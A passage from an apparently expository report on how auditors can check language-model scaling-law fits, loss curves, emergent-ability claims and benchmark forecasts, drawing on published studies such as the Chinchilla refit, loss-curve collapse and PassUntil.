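Besiroglu and colleagues noticed the problem partly because Hoffmann's team had reported a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent. An interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and the team probably had fewer than 500. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the problem arose because their fitting program averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up. This made the errors so small that the program stopped too early, close to where it had started. Hoffmann's paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

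*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) extracted the data from the chart again and got an interval about 0.045 wide, more than forty times the reported width, around a central value of 0.50. So Hoffmann's main advice still holds, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that it held up when the analysis was perturbed. The published loss formula, which loss forecasts depend on, held up less well.

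This episode is encouraging for auditing in one respect, because outsiders needed only the size, compute and loss of each run to find a serious error in a leading laboratory's fit.

### The choices behind a fit

Most published scaling laws are hard to check. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers, of which 45 fitted a quantified law. Only 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 shared their analysis code and 17 provided the scores or checkpoints. Thirteen trained a model with more than 2 billion weights. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a law can extrapolate accurately.

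They then refitted three sets of runs many times, changing one choice at a time. Leaving out models above 100 million weights greatly changed the recommended ratio of tokens to weights. Using one learning rate for every model size, instead of the best for each, also changed the results dramatically. The starting guess mattered too. On the data that Besiroglu and colleagues had recovered, a fitting program that started from Hoffmann's constants ended almost exactly where it began, although a search from 4,500 starting points found a better fit.

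If a developer chooses the formula, the range of smaller models and the fitting method after the large run has ended, it can probably find some combination that appears to have predicted the final loss. It could do this deliberately, or be misled without noticing.

A formula's close fit to small runs is weak evidence that it will predict the loss of much larger ones. *Skaling* (2026) compared Hoffmann's formula with a newer one on several collections of runs. On one collection, Hoffmann's formula explained 99.5% of the variation in loss, but its error far outside the fitted range was about three times its error inside. The newer formula nearly halved the error inside the range but barely reduced it far outside.

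### What very small models can tell

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, are more optimistic about small models than most of this literature, and they explain the limits of that optimism unusually clearly. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested them on models with up to 268 million. The results depended most on how thoroughly they searched for good training settings, such as the learning rate. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, they could see no law. With 64 they could see one, but it was imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

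Small models need this much searching because good settings are rarer for them. About 8% of the combinations tried on the 4-million-weight model came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28% at 134 million weights. But each small run takes little compute. If data grows in proportion to model size, one run with a billion weights takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. An auditor could reasonably ask a developer how many settings it tried at each size, and be suspicious of a forecast based on a few untuned runs.

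Lourie and colleagues also found that the way researchers count weights makes little difference to whether they get a usable law for the loss. This need not contradict Porian and colleagues, who were measuring an exponent for model size.

Extrapolating far beyond the data remained unreliable even with thorough tuning. Lourie and colleagues drew independent samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes and fitted a law to each sample. The laws agreed near the data but gave increasingly different predictions farther from it, because their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely. The same thing happened in the invented example, where an error of 0.01 moved c between 0.53 and 1.31.

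Assumptions about irreducible loss can change which design looks better at large scale. One comparison covered two designs that differ in where the model rescales its internal signals. The design that did worse in the experiments appeared to overtake the other at some larger scale when each had its own irreducible loss, but never did when both were assumed to have the same one.

They also worked out how to divide a budget among model sizes to make the forecast at the target as accurate as possible, but have not yet tried this in practice. Their calculation treats the fit roughly as a straight line on logarithmic axes, where mid-range runs matter least. But in the three-run example, the middle run matters most, because the developer must also estimate c from how the curve bends.

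### The shape of the curve within one run

Everything so far uses only each run's final loss. A training log contains the whole loss curve, and an auditor may want to know whether that curve looks right.

The learning-rate schedule strongly affects the shape of the loss curve. A high rate lets the model learn quickly but keeps its weights jittering. As the rate falls towards the end, the jitter subsides and the loss drops further. With a constant rate, this final drop doesn't happen. Two healthy runs can therefore have quite different losses halfway through and finish close together, so an auditor who doesn't know the schedule can infer little from a mid-run loss. The schedule also affects forecasts from small runs. Lourie and colleagues reduced the squared error of their extrapolation by 98% when they let the learning rate fall during those runs.

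Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, compared whole loss curves across model sizes. They trained each model for the length that makes best use of its compute, then plotted the reducible loss, divided by its value at the end of the run, against the share of training completed. Every curve ends at 1 by construction, but the curves for models of different sizes also coincided almost exactly along the way, which they call collapse.

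The mathematics is simple when the learning rate is constant. Suppose a model with p weights, after t tokens, has the loss

L = L₀ + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν)

where L₀ is the irreducible loss, the middle term falls with more data and the last one with a larger model. At the best training length, the two falling terms are in a fixed proportion, t^(−μ) = r p^(−ν) with r = ν/μ. After a fraction x of that training, the reducible loss divided by its final value is

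ℓ(x) = (r x^(−μ) + 1) / (r + 1)

The size p cancels out, so every model follows the same curve. For example, if r is 1 and μ is 0.3, then halfway through training, a model of any size has a reducible loss about 12% above its final value.

Other learning-rate schedules have their own common curves. The curves matched even more closely when the learning rate fell to zero. For up to the last half of training, the curves of models of different sizes then differed less than those of same-size models trained with different random seeds. This is possible because dividing by a run's own final loss removes much of the random variation that affects that run throughout.

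These models were small, with about 10 to 80 million weights, and learned from generated images and records of chess games. *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the finding to ordinary language models, using the Celerity family, which has 300 million to 3.9 billion weights and was trained at the AI chip maker Cerebras. Celerity's curves collapsed when every size had the same schedule, number of tokens per weight, and optimizer timescale. The timescale is the share of the run over which the optimizer in effect averages its updates, and it depends on the learning rate, batch size, amount of data and weight decay. Meta's Llama 2 models differed from one another in tokens per weight and timescale, and their curves do not collapse.

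A shared curve also lets a developer predict a run's final loss early in training, by finding the value that best aligns the partial curve with a smaller model's. Bergsma and colleagues used this to choose the weight decay for two larger models. They could stop after 30% of training at 1.7 billion weights and after 10% at 3.3 billion, with almost no increase in final loss. Picking the run with the lowest loss at that point failed for the smaller model. So a forecast made as early as a tenth of the way into a run may be little more than a reading of the curve.

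### What a departure from the expected curve can reveal

When Cerebras first trained its 1.8-billion-weight model, the smoothed loss curve showed a sudden rise only after 90% of training. Comparing it with the curve for the company's 500-million-weight model showed that the two had begun to separate at around 60%, when the job had restarted on a different allocation of hardware. The team traced the problem to a numerical error in the code that computes the loss, which appeared only when the software split the data into pieces of certain sizes. They fixed it and restarted from before the separation, and the new run followed the expected curve closely. This is the company's own account of a single fault, but it shows that comparison with a smaller run can reveal a problem much earlier than the larger run's loss curve alone.

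An auditor with the same two curves could have asked what happened at 60% and checked the answer against the record of restarts. The method might also reveal changes the developer hadn't declared, such as a switch to different data or a new batch size. Qiu and colleagues found that badly scaled settings could break the collapse even in small models whose final losses were virtually identical, so the shape of a loss curve can show changes that don't appear in the final loss.

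Spikes, or sudden jumps in loss, are harder to interpret. The run may recover by itself or may need to go back to an earlier checkpoint, and Bergsma and colleagues note that developers still rely on human judgement to decide which. Going back leaves traces in an unedited log, such as repeated step numbers or a gap in the timestamps. For a run of several weeks on a thousand chips, a smooth curve with no trace of a crash would be stranger than a ragged one. A developer may also have cut the abandoned stretches from the curve before publishing it. That is harmless in a chart, but the auditor needs the uncut version because the abandoned stretches used compute and produced checkpoints.

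Most departures will have ordinary explanations:

| What the log shows | Ordinary causes | Undeclared change it might reveal | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spike that fades | Unstable optimization, unusual text in a batch | A switch to other data | The order of the data, and the checkpoint from before the spike |
| Repeated steps or a gap in time | A hardware failure, a return to an earlier checkpoint | A separate branch of training, left out of the log | A list of all checkpoints and of all jobs on the same chips |
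| A faster fall than planned | A falling learning rate, repeated text | Easier data, or test questions in the training data | The learning-rate record, and the loss on a fixed text kept out of training |
| A slow drift away from smaller models | A numerical error, a different warmup, batch size or number of tokens per weight | Settings other than those declared | The configuration files, and a small model retrained with the declared settings |

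Two false alarms of this kind occurred in Celerity's own training runs. At 20 tokens per weight, the curves differed slightly early on, probably because warmup took up a different share of each run. At 234 tokens per weight, the larger models departed from the common curve late in training because their loss on the training text fell more than expected, while their loss on held-out text stayed in line with projections. An auditor should therefore ask for both training loss and held-out loss.

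The method also needs a smaller model trained with the same recipe, which a developer may not have. Without one, the auditor has to judge the run from its beginning and any similar runs. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested how well this works on 682 real training runs. They showed forecasters the first 20% of each run, along with its settings, description and code, and asked them to predict the rest. They scored the forecasts from 0 (no better than repeating the last observed value) to 1 (perfect).

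On smooth loss curves, the language model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66, and LC-PFN, a curve-fitting program that uses only the numbers, scored 0.62. Adding the logs of related runs cut the error on loss curves by 39%. On runs uploaded to Hugging Face, which often had sparse logs, every method lost most of its predictive skill. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues made a change to the training code that took effect only after the first 20% of the run. Picking the run that was ahead at that point identified the better of two runs 46% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which also read a description of the change, got all 36 pairs right. An auditor who receives a loss curve without the code and settings lacks the more informative part of the record.

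Some changes are too small for any of these methods to detect. Suppose a developer devotes 0.1% of the training tokens to material on writing computer viruses, and the model's loss on that material is 1.0 lower than on everything else. The average training loss then falls by only 0.001, so the curve would look normal to the auditor, even though 0.1% of a run the size of Olmo 3's is 5.5 billion tokens.

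## Why abilities can jump while loss falls smoothly

Scores on some tasks stay near chance in smaller models and then jump in larger ones, so even an exact forecast of final loss would leave an auditor unsure what the model will be able to do. Researchers disagree about how many of these jumps are real changes in the models and how many come from the scoring. Finer measurement can often give advance warning of jumps that come from the scoring, but other jumps may come without warning.

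### The claim of emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of examples of emergent abilities from published results, defining them as abilities that nobody could predict just by extrapolating from smaller models. On short arithmetic problems, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at 2 × 10²² FLOP. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better.

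Another of their examples is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model failed it, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM, which kept the same general design, later succeeded with about eight times the compute. An auditor who had accepted the developers' explanation would have wrongly concluded that a larger model of this kind would fail too.

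Wei and colleagues warned that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, since better training data can lower it. They also anticipated the main objection, that harsh scoring hides gradual improvement. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, the loss on the correct answer was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they thought harsh scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get partly right.

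### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring could explain much more than that. Suppose a model's loss per token falls smoothly as the model grows. The probability p of getting one token right is exp(−loss), so it rises smoothly too. If a correct answer has n tokens and the test gives credit only when all of them are right, the success rate is roughly

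pⁿ = exp(−n × loss)

For an answer of 50 tokens, this gives:

| Per-token accuracy | Loss per token | Wrong tokens, on average | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 2.5 | 7.7% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.5 | 60.5% |

The model goes from almost always failing to usually succeeding while its loss falls by less than 0.1. The number of wrong tokens falls steadily during this change, and nothing sudden happens inside the model.

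The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo concede is false. This doesn't affect a single fixed answer, because the probability of producing it is exactly exp(−total loss on that answer), but it matters a lot when an auditor has only an average over many questions. Suppose the per-token accuracy is 0.99 on one question and 0.81 on another. For the average accuracy of 0.90, the formula gives a success rate of 0.5%, but the true average is about 30%, nearly all of it from the easier question.

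To test their explanation, they gave GPT-3 models two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. When they counted the wrong tokens in the same answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models were above chance under all-or-nothing scoring. Accuracy that is low but above chance is easy to miss on a short test. For example, a model that succeeds 0.5% of the time has more than a one-in-three chance of scoring zero on 200 questions.

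Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo then looked at the BIG-Bench results that Wei had labelled as emergent, and found that over 92% of them used one of two all-or-nothing scores. They also created jumps deliberately, using image-compressing networks. Larger networks reproduced pictures with steadily less error, but the share of pictures below a chosen error limit rose abruptly. This shows that scoring can produce a jump, though not that it produced every reported one. The researchers say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

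The original score remains relevant even when a smoother one is available. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, object that substitute scores do not explain the sudden rise in the score people care about. A computer virus with 5% of its tokens wrong will probably not run, so the danger can jump even when the model improves gradually. An auditor concerned about harm therefore has good reason to use all-or-nothing scoring.

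### Abilities that wait for a loss threshold

Some abilities stay at chance under gentler scoring too. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and ran twelve tests on each. Scores on eight of the tests improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematics word problems. On these, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then gradually improved.

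Models of different sizes with the same loss got about the same scores, and loss predicted the scores better than compute did. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each. These models stayed close to chance on the four harder tests, so an auditor who saw only those models would have had no sign of what would happen at a lower loss.

To check whether the scoring was responsible, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability that the model gave to the right option, and the threshold remained. They also tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. It started falling earlier, but they argue that this was not progress on the questions. A model can lower its average Brier score from 1.5 to 0.75 without learning anything about the questions if it stops always putting all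 its probability on option A and instead gives each of the four options 25%.

Du and colleagues give the same answer to Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who had made jumps disappear by switching to the Brier score. They calculate that on the four BIG-Bench tasks in question, only the largest model did better than it would have by giving every option equal probability. They had to infer how the published scores had been normalised, so this calculation is less certain than their own experiments.

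They make a similar objection to *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022), which found that "breakthrough" tasks improve smoothly during training. Part of its evidence was that the model gave the right answers steadily higher probability. But the probability of the wrong answers rose too, and the two began to diverge only near the end of training. The model may have learned what an answer to such a question looks like before it learned which one was right.

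The results of Du and colleagues also have limits. Scores rose gradually once loss fell below the threshold, so the curve bends more than it jumps. They applied the continuous scores only to the two multiple-choice exams, so all-or-nothing scoring could still explain the flat stretch in mathematics. The figure of 2.2 holds only for their data and tokenizer.

Still, such a threshold would be very useful to an auditor who knew where it was. Du and colleagues write the score, measured from the level of guessing, as f(L) when the loss L is below a threshold η, and zero otherwise. Once a model has crossed η, a developer who trains the next one on the same data can turn a loss forecast into an ability forecast. Before any model has crossed it, nobody can work out where η is from the flat part of the curve. The loss forecast also has to be accurate enough to place the model on the correct side of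 η. In the earlier example, an error of 0.01 in one of the three small runs moved the forecast by more than 0.1.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Scores on multiple-choice tests are often hard to predict from scale, even though these tests don't require long answers. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced this problem through each step of the scoring in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). Using five families of openly available models and twelve benchmarks, they measured how closely the result on each question tracked training compute across the models in a family.

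Scoring starts with the log-probability that the model gives the right answer, out of everything it could have written. This is the negative of the loss on that answer. On ARC Challenge, a benchmark of science questions, the correlation between this log-probability and compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. The next step converts the log-probability to an ordinary probability, which doesn't change the ranking of the models, so a rank correlation stays the same.

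The correlations weakened when the scoring divided this probability by the total for all the listed options, leaving only about 40% of questions with a correlation above 0.75. Converting the result to a Brier score made little further difference, but converting it to accuracy, which gives credit only if the right option has the highest probability, weakened the correlations again. The other benchmarks had similar patterns.

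An invented example shows what goes wrong. Three models of increasing size answer a question with one right option and three wrong ones:

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Probabilities of the wrong options | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.10, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.10, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Loss on the right option | 3.22 | 2.53 | 1.20 |
| Right option's share of the four | 57% | 40% | 71% |
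| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Result | Correct | Wrong | Correct |

The loss on the right option falls at every step, but the medium model gets the question wrong because one tempting wrong option has gained even more probability. The loss on the right option doesn't measure that gain.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases. But for any given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by many orders of magnitude. Averaging over thousands of questions doesn't remove the effect of this variation on the score, because moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if one of them can compete with the right option, and these changes don't cancel out.

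These findings weaken one conclusion of the "mirage" paper, whose three authors all worked on this one too. The Brier score can make a jump look smooth, but it does not restore the close relationship with compute, so the score may still be hard to forecast. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest predicting the probability of each wrong option on each question separately, though they have not shown that this works. To try this, an auditor would need those probabilities for all the smaller models, which a developer that keeps only the final accuracies could not supply.

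### Skills too rare to move the average

A loss curve averages over every token, so a model could suddenly gain a rare skill with little change in the curve, as with the virus-writing material in the earlier example. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) proposes that smooth loss curves may consist entirely of such hidden jumps. On this account, predicting text takes a huge number of separate skills. A model either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most useful ones first.

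The mathematics is short, and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) sets out a version of it. Number the skills k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, from the most to the least often needed. Assume that the share of tokens needing skill k is proportional to k^−(1+α), with α above zero, that each token needs only one skill, and that learning the skill lowers the loss on its tokens by a fixed amount. After a model has learned the first n skills, its reducible loss is proportional to the sum of the remaining shares:

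(n+1)^−(1+α) + (n+2)^−(1+α) + … ≈ n^(−α) / α

This is a smooth power law, although the model learned each skill in a single jump. Each new skill removes about α/n of the remaining reducible loss. If α is 0.5 and the model already has 10,000 skills, the next one removes 0.005%. If the remaining reducible loss is 0.5, the average loss falls by 0.000025, which is too little to see on a chart.

Some evidence fits this picture. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* compared the loss on individual tokens across model sizes and found that it dropped abruptly for some tokens and declined gradually for others, as if predicting the latter depended on many skills. The comparison did not repeat the runs with different random seeds, so the abrupt drops might be noise. Learning may also not be made up of separate skills at all.

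Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked within training runs instead. Their method, POLCA, groups examples whose loss changes in similar ways and follows each group separately. On both synthetic arithmetic and English text, they found sudden improvements in some groups that the overall loss had hidden. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes a similar case in a version of BERT, an older language model, trained with one internal structure suppressed. Its overall loss declined gradually while it made a series of breakthroughs in using contexts of different lengths.

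An auditor can avoid the averaging by asking for the loss on a text that depends heavily on one skill, such as working attack code. This helps only with skills that somebody thought to check. The auditor could also watch for simpler components of a dangerous skill, because *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reports, from checkpoints of language models, that the models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them.

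### Luck in a training run

Whether a model has an ability can also depend on chance. Each training run starts from random weights, and a number called the seed sets these weights. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained models with the same design but different seeds, then tested them on grammar, multiple-choice questions and synthetic tasks with longer inputs than in training. Results often fell into two clusters, with some models performing well and others poorly. Depending on the seed, performance on the same task could appear to improve smoothly with model size or to jump. The clusters also appeared under continuous loss measures, so harsh scoring could not have created them.

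Suppose 10% of training runs acquire a skill at one model size, 50% at the next and 90% at a third. The probability rises steadily, but each model either has the skill or lacks it. A developer that trains its largest model only once sees just one outcome. A forecast of such a skill should therefore be a probability, and one run that failed to acquire the skill would not refute it.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) links these differences to the attention patterns that models learn. It covers Pythia, a family of open models, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights, with ten random seeds per size. Abilities appeared sharply and at unpredictable times, when a model learned which earlier tokens to use for the task. Nobody has repeated this at the scale of a leading commercial model, where ten runs would be far too expensive.

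Repeating small runs may still be worthwhile. Zhao, Qin and colleagues found that the two clusters can appear in models well below the size at which most runs succeed. An auditor could therefore get early warning of an ability from one lucky small run, even if the average small model lacks it.

### Finding one success in 100,000 attempts

OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 left out programming problems that the smaller models never solved. Hu and colleagues developed a method, PassUntil, that lets forecasts include more of them. The model attempts a problem until it has succeeded r times. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 and allowed up to about 100,000 attempts. PassUntil can distinguish a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts from one that succeeds once in 10,000, while an ordinary test would probably score both at zero.

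They trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion weights and forecast the largest model's results from the others. Their formula for the success rate of a model with N weights is

PU(N) = exp(−cN^(−α))

where c and α are positive constants. It has the same shape as OpenAI's formula for GPT-4, with model size in place of compute. If the formula holds, log(−log PU) is a straight line when plotted against log N.

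They fitted each problem separately and predicted a success rate of 5.987% on the HumanEval programming problems for one series of models. The actual rate was 5.990%. This was the most accurate of four forecasts. The least accurate was for the Emoji Movie task, which other researchers had cited as emergent. The forecast was 0.311% and the actual rate was 0.261%, an error of 19%. These are short extrapolations, because the largest model had only 1.6 times as many weights as the next largest and about 2.6 times the compute.

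For the most difficult problems, where the small models had too few successes to fit a curve, Hu and colleagues predicted the loss on the reference answer and converted it into a success rate, using a relationship they had measured on easier problems. They stress that the loss alone would not have been enough. A loss of 1.0, for instance, cannot be converted into an accuracy until someone has measured both on the same task.

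The 50-token example shows how much earlier an auditor could detect an ability. At a per-token accuracy of 0.80, a model gets the whole answer right about once in 70,000 attempts. An auditor using PassUntil with 100,000 attempts would probably see a success while the loss was still 0.22, about twice the loss at which the success rate reaches 0.5%. If every attempt failed, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that the model's success rate was below about 3 in 100,000.

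The warning gets weaker as tasks get longer. With a per-token accuracy of 0.99 on a 2,000-token program, the formula gives one success in more than 500 million attempts. Real programs can be correct in many ways, so the true rate would be higher, but probably still too low to measure by sampling. PassUntil also needs a quick automatic way to recognise success. It doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, where guessing already succeeds a quarter of the time, and it can't cover tasks that someone has to test in a laboratory.

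The estimates are also crude when r is 1. If the true rate is one in 10,000, the average of many such estimates will be about nine times too high, because a few lucky early successes dominate it. An auditor should require more successes per problem, even though this takes more attempts. Rare successes may also matter, since someone who can make thousands of attempts and recognise a good one may already have a usable ability.

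The PassUntil formula did not fit every task. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which the model must infer an unusual rule from a few examples. On five of them, performance accelerated as models grew, so a forecast from small models would have been too low. On the other three, the smallest models failed in all 100,000 attempts, which left too few data points to judge the trend.

All-or-nothing scoring of several steps does not explain the acceleration. Hu and colleagues proved that if every step follows the formula, the success rate for the whole task grows more slowly than the formula predicts, because the hardest step limits it. They suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that a faster-improving one takes over at some size. They tested this only loosely, on 20 questions per task. If they are right, an auditor could fit a nearly perfect curve to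 the early results and still be badly wrong about a larger model, because the curve would describe a mechanism that the larger model no longer uses.

### How much of each case survives

The "mirage" argument is strongest for tasks with long answers and a strict pass mark, such as GPT-3's arithmetic. It does not explain the exam results of Du and colleagues or the clusters of Zhao, Qin and colleagues, both of which persisted under continuous measures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. It leaves open which of the remaining jumps reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

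Wei and colleagues were right that many abilities do not show up on ordinary tests of smaller models. Their claim that extrapolation cannot predict such abilities was too broad, as the Emoji Movie forecast shows. But the successful forecasts needed measurements that developers rarely publish, and someone had to choose each task in advance.

Neither side gives an auditor reason to be reassured by a flat score. If a developer says that its models show no progress on some dangerous task, the auditor could apply the checks that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends for claims of emergence. The paper recommends replacing exact-match scoring with a continuous score, varying the prompts, and looking for internal changes that come before the visible jump. It also recommends separating easy questions from hard ones, because a combined score can create an apparent threshold. If the success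 rate is still zero after tens of thousands of attempts and right answers are not becoming more likely relative to wrong ones, the developer has decent evidence about the models it tested, but it still doesn't know whether the next model will cross a threshold.

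## How often forecasts of task performance have come true

If small models do better than guessing on a task, a developer can try to forecast a larger model's score. Researchers usually check such forecasts by backtesting, which means predicting the score of a model that has already finished training and comparing the prediction with the result. This is a weaker test than a forecast registered in advance, because a researcher who knows the answer can try several methods and favour the one that worked. Most published forecasts are backtests on models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming score is one of the few that a developer says it made in advance.

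### Llama 3 and the two-step method

Test scores don't follow compute as smoothly as loss does, so many forecasters work in two steps. They first predict the model's loss on the right answers to the test questions, then convert that loss into an accuracy using a curve fitted to existing models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta did this for the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion weights and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

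Meta trained small models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP and based the forecast on the model size with the lowest loss at each level of compute. In the first step, it fitted a linear relationship between training compute and the loss on the right answers in ARC Challenge, a benchmark of science questions. In the second, it fitted an S-shaped curve from that loss to accuracy. The curve is flat where models are guessing or nearly perfect, and steep in between. Meta also included its older Llama 2 models in the second step. The largest of them had used about a fiftieth of the flagship's compute, so the second step extrapolated by a factor of about 50, compared with 3,800 for the first.

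According to Meta, the forecast only slightly underestimated the flagship model's final accuracy. Meta doesn't say how large the error was or when it finalized the prediction. It used the method for benchmarks in general but shows the result for only one.

ARC Challenge scores were also easy to forecast by then. The fine-tuned flagship scored 96.9% and the fine-tuned 70-billion-weight version scored 94.8%, so a guess that the two would score the same would have been off by 2.1 points. Near the top of the scale, a small error in points can be a large relative error in the failure rate. For example, a model that scores 94% gets twice as many questions wrong as one that scores 97%.

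### A ladder of small models

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a much more detailed test. The researchers trained 16 small models (four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion weights, each on four amounts of text) and used them to predict the scores of two OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights. Training the small models took less than 1% of the compute used to train the two larger ones.

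For the first step, they fitted Hoffmann's formula, for N weights and D training tokens, to the loss on the right answers, in bits per byte. For the second step, they fitted an S-shaped curve to about 1,400 checkpoints. The results for MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects, were

L = 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24 + 0.45

accuracy = 1 − 0.74 / (1 + e^(−4.83(L − 0.62)))

For the 13-billion-weight model, trained on 5 trillion tokens, the first formula gives a loss of 0.72 and the second gives an accuracy of about 54%. The model actually scored about 51.5%, and Bhagia and colleagues report that their forecast missed this by 0.3 points. Rounding in the constants can explain why the formulas give a higher accuracy than the reported forecast. If the first exponent were 0.226, which also rounds to 0.23, the result would be 1.5 points lower. An auditor therefore needs the unrounded constants to reproduce a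 forecast.

Bhagia and colleagues also tried loss on ordinary web text as the intermediate quantity. The table gives the errors of both versions in percentage points:

| Test | Number of questions | Loss on right answers: 7B, 13B | Loss on web text: 7B, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6, 0.3 | 1.1, 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2, 2.1 | 3.7, 4.7 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.8, 0.9 | 0.6, 1.2 |
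| Social IQa | 1,954 | 1.2, 1.7 | 3.7, 4.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1, 3.5 | 4.2, 5.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 5.2, 3.7 | 1.0, 5.1 |
| ARC Easy | 2,376 | 8.0, 10.0 | 1.0, 1.7 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4, 11.1 | 0.9, 2.5 |
| Average (calculated) | | 3.8, 4.2 | 2.0, 3.5 |

ARC Challenge, which Meta forecast well, was the worst forecast of the eight benchmarks here. The method predicted that the 7-billion-weight model would score about 51%, but it scored about 61%. The benchmark has 1,172 questions, so chance in which questions were chosen would explain a miss of around 3 points at most. Once the smaller target model had finished training, guessing that the larger one would match its score would have been off by only about 2 points, compared with 11 for the forecast.

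Using a different intermediate quantity cut the error on ARC Challenge from about 10 points to 1 but made the HellaSwag forecasts worse. Bhagia and colleagues still recommend the loss on right answers for general use, because it did better on the two largest tests and because loss on web text may be a poor guide to unfamiliar kinds of tasks. But they compared the options on the same two target models, so a forecast registered in advance should state which intermediate quantity it uses.

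They hoped to identify unpredictable tests in advance from how much the results fluctuated over the last ten checkpoints of their largest small model. Across ten tests, the fluctuation in loss correlated with the error in the second step at 0.82. That correlation depends heavily on one very noisy test, WinoGrande. Without it, the published figures give only about 0.33.

The forecasts also got worse when the small models were trained with less compute relative to the target. For the 7-billion-weight model, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12% when the small models' combined compute fell from 3.2% of the target's to 0.1%. For a 32-billion-weight target, the same 16 small models used 0.45% as much compute as the target. The errors were larger overall, but still within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa.

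All these results are for a test format in which the software compares the model's loss on each full answer. In the more familiar format, where the model sees all the options and picks a letter, small models do no better than guessing. To forecast MMLU scores in that format, Bhagia and colleagues had to use checkpoints from the target models, taken up to about halfway through training for one model and a quarter of the way through for the other. Their forecasts were off by only 0.3 and 0.4 points. During training, each model's letter-format scores began to rise rapidly at about the same time on every test, which suggests that the model was learning how to answer by letter. An auditor who saw only these scores might mistake the rise for a sudden gain in knowledge.

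### Averages and single tasks

Forecasts of an average over many tasks have done much better than forecasts of individual tasks. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion weights on three datasets. They predicted the share of wrong answers from the loss L on web text, using the formula

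error(L) = ε − k × e^(−γL)

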